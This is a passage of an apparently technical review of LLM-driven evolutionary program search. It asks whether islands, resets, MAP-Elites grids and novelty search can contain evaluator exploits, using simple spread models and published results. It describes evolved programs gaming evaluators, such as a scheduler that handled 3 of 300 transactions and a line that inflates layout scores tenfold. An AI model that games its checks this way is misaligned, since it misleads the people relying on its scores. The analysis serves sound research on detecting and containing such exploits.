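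Neither extreme is firm evidence, because among 30 harnesses a few will look very good or very bad by chance. Correcting for this raises the best harness's *p*-value from 0.023 to 0.678. The complete recipe's result is about as extreme in the other direction, so it is only weak evidence that the recipe does harm. But the study doesn't support the idea that grids and islands reliably raise scores. The recipe's only nominally significant gain was on the Heilbronn problem with one of the four models.

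Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about islands. Gupta and colleagues added components cumulatively, so they tested islands only in combination with the grid and the inspiration programs. The runs were also short. If a search of 160 programs has five islands, each island gets 32 programs, a tiny fraction of what a FunSearch island gets between resets. A mechanism that prevents stagnation over days may have no effect in such a short search.

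### Independent sampling at the same cost

Independent sampling separates programs most completely, because the model writes each one from the task description alone and never sees an earlier program. Researchers often use it as a baseline for evolutionary search, generating the same number of programs with each method.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that comparing methods by the number of programs generated favours evolution. Language-model use is counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text. In an evolutionary search, the prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. Generating one program therefore used between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. An independent sample used between about 4,000 and 6,000, so the same number of tokens allowed almost six times as many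 attempts on average.

The study compared evolutionary search with independent sampling on equal budgets, using GPT-5 mini for both. It ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule) on five tasks: circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and three problems in computer systems. Each system had 40 runs of 200 iterations on each task, for 600 runs in total. For independent sampling, the study drew 8,000 samples per task.

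At equal token cost, evolution's lead over independent sampling was at most 5 per cent on 12 of the 15 combinations and 23 to 28 per cent on the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. OpenEvolve finished 1 per cent behind independent sampling on a task about broadcasting data between cloud regions, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Excluding exploits changed the comparison with independent sampling far more than matching token counts did. The largest apparent lead was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. The winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the evaluator accepted it. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. With exploits excluded, comparing methods at equal token counts instead of equal numbers of programs lowered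 the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07.

Evolution's lead over independent sampling also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1 to 7 per cent on circle packing and by 17 to 26 per cent on the Heilbronn problem, similar to the earlier results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead averaged 30 per cent on the three systems problems and was between 53 and 59 per cent on the broadcasting task. The main comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out, so it left out about four fifths of the evolutionary search. Evolution was still improving then and sampling had nearly levelled off, so a larger budget might have widened the gap.

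Independent sampling can therefore often match evolutionary search, but not on every task or with every model. Where it does, keeping programs completely separate lowers the score very little. The comparison doesn't show what islands or grids add to an evolving population, because independent samples inherit nothing from earlier programs.

### Many short searches or one long one

Independent runs fall between sampling and a connected population. Programs inherit from others in the same run, but nothing passes between runs, so the runs work like islands without migration or resets.

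Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, reimplemented FunSearch with Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared eight short runs with a single long one. The long run had 50 times the token budget of one short run and cost $25, while the eight short runs cost $4 in total. The three tasks were the cap-set problem, finding as many whole numbers as possible within a fixed range that meet a condition from the theory of prime numbers, and choosing points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Higher scores are better in all three.

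| Task | Average of eight short runs | Best of eight short runs | Long run, resets every 15 minutes | Long run, resets every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set | 348 | 379 | 370 | 349 |
| Whole numbers in a range | 503 | 582 | 498 | 561 |
| Points without isosceles triangles | 86.6 | 90 | 90 | 86 |

Ellenberg and colleagues conclude that running many short searches is far better than extending one. The scores mostly support this, although the long run with frequent resets tied with the best short run on the isosceles problem. The comparison has only one long run per setting, but two of the six long runs scored below the average short run despite having 50 times the budget, and another scored only one point above that average.

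They suggest that a long run may get stuck with its earlier choices, because the prompts keep showing them to the model. Resetting an island doesn't remove those choices, because the island restarts with a program from the same run, so only a new run starts without them. It is unclear from the table how often to reset, as the shorter interval did better on two tasks and the longer one on the third.

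Some selection between separate runs can help. Gupta and colleagues used their stored runs to simulate a search that starts twelve runs with various harnesses, stops the weakest after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the full length, and finishes only one. This costs as much as five full runs. The average score across the twelve pairs was 85.75 per cent. Five full runs of the simplest harness averaged 84.35, and five full runs with different harnesses averaged 84.54. Using a variety of harnesses gained only 0.2 points over the simple baseline, and stopping weak runs early gained another 1.2. (Variety did more to protect against a bad choice, since repeating one randomly chosen harness five times averaged 82.49.)

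### New ideas, retuning and overfitting

A rising score may reflect a new algorithm, better constants in an old one or a closer fit to the evaluator's test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every edit in EvoTrace with one or more of nine types. Its labels agreed well overall with a person's labels on a sample of 200 edits. The most common type was retuning numerical constants. Edits that changed a program's overall structure were less common but improved the score more often, with odds about 1.55 times as high. Edits that brought in an external library had the highest odds, at 3.6 times, but this was the only type on which the model and the person did not agree well.

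To find out how much retuning alone could achieve, they took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept each program's structure fixed and let a standard optimiser adjust the constants. With only 24 evaluations per program, this improved 22 of the 36. They also compared 15 of the retuned programs with the best score the original run ever reached, and 13 matched or exceeded it. In one Heilbronn run, the search finished at 0.521 after 100 iterations, while a retuned program from partway through the same run scored 0.886.

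Much of the late progress on the mathematical tasks therefore required no new idea. Two lineages that differ only in their constants are the same algorithm, so they count as one. If one relies on a family-specific exploit, the other probably does too.

On the contest problems, the search used scores from public test cases, while the organisers judge entries on private ones, which can serve as a held-out check for overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from 30 combinations of system and problem on the private cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they were tested on. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both have islands, but on one problem OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

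## Can separate islands and periodic resets contain an exploit?

Simple models give a rough idea of how an exploit would spread between islands, and some of them can be checked against research on older evolutionary algorithms. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, so each model's description below begins with them.

### Takeover in a single population

Suppose a population has a fixed size, and each generation consists entirely of unedited copies of programs from the one before. A program's chance of being chosen for each copy is proportional to its score. Scores never change, and the exploit scores *s* times as high as every honest program.

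The odds of the exploit are the number of programs that have it divided by the number that don't. Leaving chance aside, selection multiplies these odds by *s* in every generation, so after *t* generations

odds(*t*) = *s*<sup>*t*</sup> × odds(0).

This follows from a more general solution in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991). With any number of competing types, each type's share after *t* generations is proportional to its starting share times the *t*-th power of its score.

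If one program in 100 has the exploit, the odds start at 1 to 99. With *s* = 2, the odds double each generation, so the exploit's share is 98.8 per cent after 13 generations and 99.4 per cent after 14. Rudolph defines takeover time as the time from a single copy of the best individual until the whole population consists of copies. Goldberg and Deb measure only until all but one are copies, which is 99 per cent in a population of 100.

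How fast an exploit spreads depends heavily on the rule for choosing parents. In a tournament of two, the search draws two programs at random and copies the better one. An honest program is copied only if both are honest, so the honest share is squared in every generation, however large the exploit's lead in score. The table shows how many generations the exploit takes to exceed 99 per cent of the population.

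| Exploit's score, relative to honest programs | Score-proportional selection | Tournaments of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | 924 | 9 |
| 1.10 times | 97 | 9 |
| 2 times | 14 | 9 |
| 10 times | 4 | 9 |

Rules based on rank therefore slow down a huge exploit a little and speed up a tiny one enormously. Goldberg and Deb found even faster growth in Genitor, an algorithm that creates one new individual at a time and replaces the current worst with it. They suggest this is one reason Genitor needs large or multiple populations to avoid converging too early.

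A new exploit can also die out by chance, because it begins as a single copy. If each generation replaces the last, an exploit with *s* = 2 dies out about a fifth of the time, and one with *s* = 1.10 about four fifths of the time. FunSearch and MAP-Elites lack this protection, because FunSearch keeps every valid program until a reset empties the island, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program in each cell until a better one arrives.

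A large exploit takes over a FunSearch island almost at once. At the starting temperature of 0.1, a program that scores 10 among programs that score 1 gets practically every draw from the next round on. In the remaining models, each island is therefore either honest or exploited (taken over by the exploit).

### Migration around a ring

Suppose *K* islands form a ring and each sends programs to the next one at fixed intervals. If the exploit is always among the migrants and always takes over its new island before the next migration, each migration spreads it to one more island, so it reaches all *K* islands after *K* − 1 migrations.

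With five islands and a migration every five generations, as in MadEvolve, an exploit takes four migrations, or about 20 generations, to reach every island. Two migrations are enough if each island sends programs to both neighbours, and one is enough if each island sends programs to all the others.

Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) kept these MadEvolve settings when they applied the system to Bitcoin trading strategies. Two of their runs lasted 334 generations. If exploits spread as the model assumes, one that appeared in any of the first 300 generations would have had time to reach every island.

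Alba and Luque (2004), in *Growth Curves and Takeover Time in Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms*, timed this kind of spread on a one-way ring of eight islands with 512 individuals each. They placed one best individual on a random island and let selection and migration spread it, running each setting 100 times. They chose both parents and migrants by tournaments of two. The table compares their results, in generations, with the seven migrations the simple model predicts.

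| Generations between migrations | Predicted by the simple model | Measured with eight migrants | Measured with one migrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 34 | 51 |
| 4 | 28 | 42 | 72 |
| 16 | 112 | 118 | 123 |
| 64 | 448 | 454 | 457 |

The model is accurate when migration is rare, because each island fills with copies of the best individual long before the next migration, and the spread then stops until that migration. When migration happens in every generation, the best individual is still uncommon on its island and the migrants often don't include it, so it spreads much more slowly than the model predicts. Alba and Luque's formula for takeover time starts with the same term, the migration interval multiplied by one less than the number of islands, and adds a correction for the time the islands take to fill.

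Sending fewer migrants does little to delay takeover when migrations are far apart. With 64 generations between migrations, sending one migrant instead of eight delays takeover by only three generations. Lengthening the interval from 16 to 64 generations delays it by more than 330 generations.

Rare migration therefore slows the spread of an exploit. Suppose an exploit appears on one of five islands with 300 generations left on each, or 1,500 in total. If programs migrate every five generations around a one-way ring, the other four islands stay free of the exploit for 5, 10, 15 and 20 generations. That is 50 generations, about 3 per cent of the total. If programs migrate every 100 generations, the other islands stay free of it for 100, 200, 300 and 300 generations, which is 60 per cent of the total.

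Some island models adjust the migration interval during the search. *Design and Analysis of Schemes for Adapting Migration Intervals* (Mambrini and Sudholt, 2015) proposes schemes that lengthen the interval while the best score stays the same and shorten it after an improvement, so that new best solutions spread quickly. An exploit looks like an improvement, so it would shorten the interval just when a longer one would slow its spread. If the interval fell from five generations to one, the exploit could reach the other four islands in about four generations instead of 20, provided it took hold on each island within one generation.

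With no migration, the exploit stays on its island, and the other islands remain free of it unless it arises there independently. But a search that returns its highest-scoring program still returns the exploit.

### How likely the islands are to find the exploit

Suppose each of ten isolated islands has a 5 per cent chance of finding the exploit during a run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one finds it is

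1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

Ten islands are more likely than one to produce an exploit because they generate more programs. If one new program in a million contains the exploit, an island that generates about 51,000 programs has a 5 per cent chance of producing it. Ten such islands generate about 513,000 programs in total and have a 40 per cent chance, the same as a single island that generates that many. As long as every new program has the same chance of containing the exploit, dividing a fixed number of programs among more islands doesn't change the chance of producing it.

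Splitting the population into isolated islands changes how much honest work survives. In a single population, the exploit takes over in 40 per cent of runs and leaves no honest programs to continue from. With ten isolated islands, an average of 9.5 stay honest, and the chance that exploits take over all ten is about one in ten trillion. But a search that returns only its highest-scoring program returns an exploit 40 per cent of the time with either setup.

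The figure of one in ten trillion assumes that the islands are independent, but they usually share a mutation model and a task description. If something in the task description prompts the model to write the exploit, the model may write it on every island. In the extreme case, 5 per cent of searches would have ten exploited islands and the rest would have none. The average would still be 0.5 exploited islands per search, but any search with an exploit would have no unexploited islands left.

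Isolation can protect very little against a more common exploit. If the edit appears once in 10,000 programs instead of once in a million, each island of 51,000 programs has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding it.

### Resets that copy the winner

FunSearch's islands exchange programs only when a reset empties the weaker half and restarts each emptied island from the best program of a random survivor. If one of the ten islands has an exploit that outscores every honest program, and no island discovers anything new, the exploited island survives the reset. Each of the five emptied islands then has a one-in-five chance of receiving the exploit, so the expected number of exploited islands rises from one to two.

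More generally, if *x* islands are exploited and *x* is at most five, all of them survive. Each emptied island receives the exploit with probability *x*/5, so the expected number afterwards is

*x* + 5 × *x*/5 = 2*x*.

The expected number of islands with the exploit thus doubles at each reset until at least half have it. All five survivors then carry the exploit, and the next reset spreads it to all ten islands. If every reset matched the average exactly, the number would go from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 10.

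How fast the exploit spreads depends on chance. In about 33 per cent of cases, the first reset doesn't copy it, because 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33. The exploit has filled all ten islands after three resets in 38 per cent of cases, after four in 76 per cent and after five in 92 per cent. On average, filling them takes almost exactly four resets, or 16 hours. The two-day experiment whose cost Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated would allow about 12 resets.

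Adding islands slows an exploit's spread less with periodic resets than in a one-way ring. Going from ten islands to 100 raises the number of migrations needed for the exploit to reach every island in the ring from 9 to 99. With resets, the number needed rises only from four to seven, if the number of islands with the exploit doubles at each reset as expected.

Resets also reduce variety when no lineage has an advantage. If the ten islands are ranked at random at every reset, the chance that two randomly chosen islands trace back to the same island just before the reset is 7/45, or about 16 per cent. After 12 resets, the chance that they share a founder from after the start of the run is about 87 per cent. An island without the exploit is therefore less of an alternative than it seems, since it probably descends from the same program as the other islands.

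A reset can remove an exploit if the island containing it ranks in the bottom half, which happens when the exploit adds too little to the score to make up for an otherwise poor program. Resets won't remove an exploit that adds a lot to the score this way.

A very small exploit gives an island almost no advantage in the ranking. To break ties, the reset routine in CodePDE's copy of FunSearch's database adds random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the islands' best scores. The tolerance that ShinkaEvolve's checking script allowed in circle packing was worth only 0.00000026 in total. An island with that lead would outrank an otherwise equal one about 57 per cent of the time. The exploit could still spread, because the reset copies the best program and the tiny gain could decide which program that is, but only about as fast as a lineage without an exploit.

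### Restarts from scratch

An emptied island could instead restart from the user's initial program, so that no reset copies an exploit to another island. But if only the weaker half of the islands restarts, an island with an exploit stays in the stronger half and never restarts, while weaker islands without an exploit lose their programs.

Such a search can still slowly accumulate exploits. Suppose one island is exploited at the start and each honest island has a 5 per cent chance of finding the exploit in each four-hour period. After 12 periods, about five of the ten islands would be exploited. This is far slower than with FunSearch's resets, but the ranking still favours every island that finds the exploit.

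Restarting all the islands clears the exploit from the population, but it also erases everything the honest lineages have achieved. If a good honest solution takes 40 hours of continuous development, a search that restarts everything every four hours will never reach it. With the same 5 per cent risk per four hours, an island that runs undisturbed for 40 hours has a 60 per cent chance of staying honest, since 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60. Of ten isolated islands, about six would therefore still have honest lineages after the full 40 hours.

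On some tasks, starting again costs little. The eight short runs that Ellenberg and colleagues compared with one much longer run usually produced a better result for less money. But short runs may also stop well below what is possible. On the cap-set problem, Ellenberg and colleagues made eight short runs with each of seven language models, and none of the 56 runs found a set of more than 448 points, compared with the record of 512. (Their long runs with one of the models didn't come close to the record either.)

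A restart can also miss a program that the mutation model is still writing. Each prompt from CodePDE's database records which island its examples came from, and the model's reply goes back to that island. According to a comment in the code, a reset may happen in between if the system's parts run in parallel, but the code ignores this for simplicity. A reply to a prompt containing the exploit could therefore arrive on an island that has just restarted from scratch, and a single late program with a score of 10 could take over again. To prevent this, the system would have to discard replies to prompts from before the restart. It would also have to clear its record of the best program so far, or it could still return the old exploit.

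### When isolation helps

Mathematical work on island models shows that isolation can rescue a search from a trap, and the proofs make clear what kind of trap. Frahnow and Kötzing (2018), in *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima*, study a problem called FORK. The candidates are strings of *n* zeros and ones, and the score is the number of ones, with two exceptions:

- One string with *r* zeros scores *n* + 1. This is the trap.
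- Another string, with its *r* zeros in different places, scores *n* + 2. This is the best solution.

A search that flips bits at random easily reaches the string of all ones, which scores *n*. To improve further, it has to flip exactly the right *r* bits at once, and it is as likely to reach the trap first as the best solution. Getting from the trap to the best solution requires flipping 2*r* bits at once, which takes far longer.

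Frahnow and Kötzing proved that a single search needs on the order of *n*<sup>2*r*</sup> evaluations. If every island sends its best string to every other island, getting the best solution onto all of them takes on the order of *n*<sup>1.5*r*</sup> evaluations, even with the best migration interval and number of islands. A ring with rare migration needs only about *n*<sup>*r*</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor. For *n* = 100 and *r* = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to 100 million, one million and 10,000 evaluations.

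The ring does better because the trap spreads through it slowly. When all islands are connected, the trap can take over every island after one migration. In a ring, some islands stay free of the trap long enough to find the best solution, which then replaces the trap wherever it arrives because it scores one point more.

This result becomes a disadvantage when an exploit outscores every honest program. If the string with *n* + 2 is the exploit and the string with *n* + 1 is the best honest program, the same proof shows that the ring spreads the exploit to every island very effectively.

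*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), a survey of such proofs, describes another family of problems on which islands succeed. The migration interval has to be long enough for islands that took a wrong route to fall behind those that took the right one, so that "migration only transmits the right information". Waiting longer doesn't make islands with an exploit fall behind, unless some islands use a different evaluator.

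Isolation can work against an exploit with a fixed payoff, because honest programs may eventually overtake it. Suppose a faulty evaluator for the four-points task gives 0.95 to any program that returns an empty list. Honest programs currently score 0.90 and improve by 0.004 per generation, so they pass 0.95 in the 13th generation. Five islands form a one-way ring, and the exploit doesn't arise independently on the honest islands.

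If migration happens every generation and the exploit takes hold at once, it reaches all the islands after four generations, and no honest lineage is left to overtake it. With migration every five generations, the exploit captures a second island in generation 5 and a third in generation 10. By generation 15, the two remaining islands have reached 0.96, so the exploit can no longer displace their programs. These honest programs then start to spread around the ring, and by generation 25 they have replaced the exploit everywhere.

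This recovery isn't possible with the line that multiplies the coordinates by 10. Programs with that line can improve their layouts as quickly as honest programs do, and their scores stay ten times as high. A small lead from an exploit is therefore safe only if honest programs can overtake it.

Isolation also helps against family-specific exploits. Suppose two of ten islands have programs that end in a numerical optimiser, and only those programs can use the flaw. If each has a 5 per cent chance of finding the exploit, the chance that at least one island finds it is just under 10 per cent, and the other eight are safe unless their programs change. Migration removes this protection because it copies the whole program, including the optimiser the exploit needs. The exploit can then spread around the ring or through resets as easily as a general one.

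Isolation works best against both kinds of exploit when migration is rare or absent, but a search without migration does worse on tasks that require many correct choices in a row. Frahnow and Kötzing also consider a chain of FORK problems, in which each problem counts only once the search has solved all the earlier ones. An independent run has an even chance of avoiding the trap in each problem, so it gets through ten in a row about once in 1,024 attempts. With ten isolated islands, the chance that at least one avoids every trap is roughly 1 per cent.

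## Does a MAP-Elites grid or novelty search confine an exploit to one niche?

Unlike islands, a MAP-Elites grid separates programs by their descriptors, and a new program competes only with the elite in its cell. An exploit stays in a few cells if it changes a property that the grid measures. If it leaves those properties almost unchanged, it can replace the elites that don't use it in every cell, and the grid ends up full of varied programs that all exploit the same flaw.

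### Grids that measure code

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used a typical grid based on program text. It used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for what a language model should discard from its working memory. The grid's axes are source code length and the distance between programs' embeddings.

Suppose the four-points task has a grid of this kind with ten bins on each axis, and all 100 cells hold exploit-free programs that score about 0.9. Adding the line that multiplies the coordinates by 10 hardly changes a program's length or embedding, so a child that gains this line usually lands in its parent's cell, scores about 9 and replaces its parent.

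To estimate how fast the grid falls, assume that:

- the system draws parents evenly from the 100 cells
- one in ten offspring of honest parents gains the exploit
- every child lands in its parent's cell, and no child loses the exploit.

When *h* cells are still honest, the next offspring captures one of them with probability 0.1 × *h*/100, so the average wait is 1,000/*h* offspring. Adding up the waits gives

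half the cells: 1,000 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/51) ≈ 690 offspring

all the cells: 1,000 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/1) ≈ 5,190 offspring.

Mathematicians call this the coupon-collector problem because it resembles completing a set of cards bought at random. The last cells take longest because the system rarely draws them. Once only one honest cell remains, it survives for another 1,000 offspring on average.

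Both times are inversely proportional to how often the exploit appears. If one offspring in 100 gains it, programs with the exploit occupy half the cells after about 6,900 offspring and all of them after about 51,900. Many searches are shorter than that. The longest runs in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues produced 1,600 programs, enough for programs with the exploit to occupy about 80 of the grid's 100 cells at the 10 per cent rate and about 15 at the 1 per cent rate.

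Once an exploit occupies a cell, no honest program can replace it, because honest scores in this task stop at 1. The guarantee in *GAE* that the QD-score, the total score of the grid, never falls also holds here. It rises from about 90 to about 900 as the exploit spreads, so anyone who monitors the search by QD-score sees a tenfold improvement.

The calculation assumes that each cell has to acquire the exploit separately. In practice, a program can pass the exploit to children that land in new cells because other edits changed their length or embedding. Suppose the mutation model writes the exploit only once, every descendant keeps it, and one child in five lands in a different cell chosen at random. Inheritance alone then spreads the exploit to half the grid after about 2,550 offspring and to all of it after about 5,130. Real children are more likely to land in nearby cells, which slows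 the spread, but the exploit can still spread through the grid even if the mutation model rarely writes it.

A constant rate of 10 per cent is also a simplification. OpenEvolve's prompts to the mutation model include inspiration programs from the grid, so more prompts contain the exploit as it spreads.

A grid based on code can keep an exploit that needs a lot of code out of some cells. For example, the family-specific exploit works only for programs with a numerical optimiser. If every such program has at least 600 characters and the length bins are 200 characters wide, the exploit can't appear in the three shortest bins, which contain 30 of the 100 cells. The multiplying line is short enough to appear in almost any cell.

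### Grids that measure the output

The largest coordinate in the program's output could replace the embedding axis, with nine equal bins for values from 0 to 1 and a tenth for everything above 1. Multiplying the corners of the square by 10 raises the largest coordinate from 1 to 10, so the child would fall in the tenth bin and would not replace its parent. The tenth bin would contain one cell for each of the ten lengths, so this exploit could occupy at most ten of the 100 cells, however long the search ran.

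Of the other 90 cells, 80 can hold only weaker layouts. If no coordinate exceeds 0.5, the four points lie in a square of side 0.5 and can't score more than 0.5. By the same reasoning, only the ten cells in the highest honest bin can hold a layout that scores above 0.89. The weaker layouts may still be useful as starting points, but good honest answers occupy no more cells than the exploit does.

The descriptor can also place an exploit in an honest bin. A program that multiplies its coordinates by −10 places the corners at (0, 0), (−10, 0), (0, −10) and (−10, −10). It scores 10, but its largest coordinate is 0, so it lands in the lowest honest bin. Multiplying by 10 and then subtracting 9.5 gives a largest coordinate of 0.5, which puts the program in a middle bin. With different shifts, the same exploit can take over all 100 cells. Measuring the width of the output, the larger of its horizontal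 and vertical extents, prevents this because four points with a width of at most 1 can't score more than 1, wherever they lie.

Width is also a natural thing for a designer to measure without a particular flaw in mind. The strongest argument for behaviour descriptors is that a broad measurement like this can isolate an exploit nobody foresaw, but only if the exploit alters the measurement. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), the programs estimate how far a planning problem is from being solved. The grid sorts them by how well their estimates guide the search and how fast they run, so only programs that behave alike compete directly. An exploit that raised the score but changed neither property would spread through that grid just as the multiplying line spreads through a grid based on code.

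How the bins are set also matters. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* uses OpenEvolve's method, which divides the range between the lowest and highest values seen so far into equal bins. This helps when nobody knows the range in advance, but it lets an exploit change the bin boundaries. Suppose a program stretches its layout to a width of 1,000, and the system sorts all programs again using the new range. Each of the ten bins is now about 100 wide. Honest programs, with widths of at most 1, fall into the lowest bin together with programs that stretch their layouts by 10, and lose their cells to those programs. A fixed bin for everything wider than 1 would prevent this.

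Some archives have no fixed cells. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes a type that admits a new solution if it is farther than a set distance from every stored one, or better than its nearest neighbours. With a minimum distance of 0.1 between widths, only about ten honest programs fit between 0 and 1, but any number of stretched programs fit above 1, so this type of archive doesn't cap the exploit's share.

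### How the grid chooses parents

An exploit that holds ten of 100 cells supplies 10 per cent of the parents only if the system draws parents evenly. If the system instead uses FunSearch's formula at a temperature of 1, and the ten exploited elites score 10 while the other 90 score 1, the exploit supplies 99.9 per cent of the parents. The honest elites keep their cells but have almost no offspring, so the honest part of the grid stops improving. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* warns of this mechanism, in which one program with an inflated score dominates parent selection and makes the rest of the search meaningless.

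Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that choosing solutions uniformly at random weakens selection as the grid fills, because each solution becomes less likely to be chosen. They still report surprisingly good results with uniform selection, although other rules can make the search converge faster.

One alternative they describe is a curiosity score for each parent, which rises when one of its offspring enters the collection and falls when one is rejected. Algorithms that used this score did consistently better than many others in the tests cited. In a grid based on code, honest parents that have reached a good layout seldom produce anything better, while a parent with the exploit can displace honest elites whenever its children land in new cells. The curiosity score would therefore direct more of the search towards the exploit until few honest cells were left.

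### Elites that got lucky

The closest experimental evidence comes from grids with noisy measurements, mostly in simulated robotics. A cell that keeps whichever program has the highest recorded score tends to keep the luckiest one. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, explain that a mediocre solution with one lucky evaluation can stay in the grid until the search ends because no later solution beats its recorded score, and an exploit persists for the same reason.

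In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) used MAP-Elites and four other algorithms to train simulated robots to walk. They evaluated each solution only once because they had limited computing power. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the best MAP-Elites solution had a recorded score of 2,648.31, above the 2,500 that counts as having learned to walk. But when the researchers watched it, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell over.

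Tjanaka and colleagues ran every Hopper elite ten more times, and the new scores averaged 509 points below the recorded ones. Their other figures imply an average recorded score of about 1,470, so roughly a third of the apparent performance came from luck.

Noise can also affect the descriptors. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) evolved controllers for a swarm of drones that had to explore an area, maintain a communication network and locate a radio transmitter. Performance on each task was one axis of a 10,000-cell grid. The researchers calculated the score, which rewarded gentle movement, directly from the controller's settings, so only the three performance measurements varied from one simulation to the next.

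The table shows how many cells each grid filled when the search averaged one, five or ten simulations per controller, and how many were still occupied after the researchers ran every stored controller 100 more times and sorted the controllers again.

| Simulations per controller during the search | Cells filled | Cells filled after 100 more simulations each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 |
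| 10 | 1,841 | 743 |

Going from one simulation to five removed a third of the stored controllers but made the grid more accurate. All three searches ended with a similar number of cells that survived the recheck. The recheck makes every grid look somewhat emptier than it should, because the search had no chance to refill vacated cells. Engebraaten and colleagues suspect that MAP-Elites favours erratic controllers because they sometimes land in hard-to-reach cells, where they face little competition.

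Errors of this kind would weaken a grid that separates exploits by their output. For example, the exploit might already fill its ten cells in the four-points grid when the system misreads the width of one in 100 stretched layouts and files it in a random honest cell. The layout's score of about 9 lets it stay there. If one in ten children of honest parents gains the exploit and children of exploited parents always keep it, the exploit takes over about 11 of the 90 honest cells within 5,000 offspring. Measuring each width several times would make these errors rarer.

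### Deep grids and repeated evaluation

The simplest remedy for noise is to evaluate each program several times and use the average. Suppose 100 programs with a true score of 0.9 compete for one cell, and the evaluator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the winner's recorded score will be about 1.03 if each program is evaluated once, and about 0.93 if each is evaluated 25 times. But reducing the error to a fifth takes 25 times as many evaluations.

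Flageat and Cully's deep grids avoid the extra evaluations by storing many solutions in each cell, 50 in their experiments. The system picks a cell at random, then draws a parent from it with probability proportional to score. Each new solution enters its cell whatever its score, replacing a random occupant if the cell is full. A solution that scored well by luck therefore can't keep its place indefinitely, while one that is actually good produces many similar offspring that gradually fill the cell.

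The experiments compared deep grids with ordinary MAP-Elites, repeated sampling and adaptive sampling, which re-evaluates an elite whenever a new solution competes for its cell. The three tasks were a standard optimisation problem, a robotic arm and a six-legged robot, all with artificial noise in both scores and descriptors. Deep grids handled noisy descriptors much better, reached competitive scores and needed fewer evaluations.

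Against an exploit, deep grids restore the chance that a new exploit dies out before it spreads, which ordinary MAP-Elites lacks. Suppose one of the 50 programs in a cell scores *s* times as high as the others, and all children stay in the cell with the same score as their parents. This is a standard model in population genetics, the Moran process, and the program's descendants eventually fill the cell with probability

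(1 − 1/*s*)/(1 − 1/*s*<sup>50</sup>).

In a deep grid, an exploit that scores 1.10 times as high as honest programs has about a 9 per cent chance of taking over its cell, and one that scores ten times as high has a 90 per cent chance. The grid therefore usually discards the lower-scoring exploit the first time it appears, but not the higher-scoring one. If the mutation model keeps writing the lower-scoring exploit, that exploit will eventually take over too. In an ordinary grid, either exploit takes over the cell as soon as it appears.

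Flageat and Cully (2023) confirm in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* that luck is a general problem for these grids. They report that final collections can consist mostly of solutions that scored well by luck but perform poorly. To measure this, they evaluate the solutions in each cell 512 times and build a corrected grid from the medians. They also point out that random replacement in deep grids makes it hard to settle on the best solutions. One of their new methods re-evaluates the whole stored collection every generation.

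In *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) obtained similarly repeatable results by combining information from many neighbouring solutions before adding one to the grid. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) and *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) continue work on the problem.

None of this removes a deterministic exploit, which gains as much in the 512th evaluation as in the first. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* treats ordinary MAP-Elites as the special case in which scores and descriptors have no variance, and the multiplying line still works in that case.

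Some remedies for noise could even help an exploit. Flageat and Cully treat reproducibility as desirable and describe methods that favour solutions with consistent results. Such methods could favour a program that gets the same undeserved score every time. The swarm and Hopper results show how firmly a grid retains an overrated program, but the methods that corrected those grids would leave an exploit in place. Removing it would require re-evaluating programs with a different evaluator.

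### Searching for novelty instead of score

Novelty search takes the score out of selection altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, argued that an objective function can prevent a search from reaching its objective by rewarding steps in the wrong direction. Novelty search instead rewards programs for behaving differently from the programs before them. The novelty of a program *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours,

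*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*=1</sub><sup>*k*</sup> dist(*x*, *μ<sub>i</sub>*),

where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th nearest neighbour among the current population and an archive of earlier programs. The user has to decide what counts as behaviour and how to measure distance.

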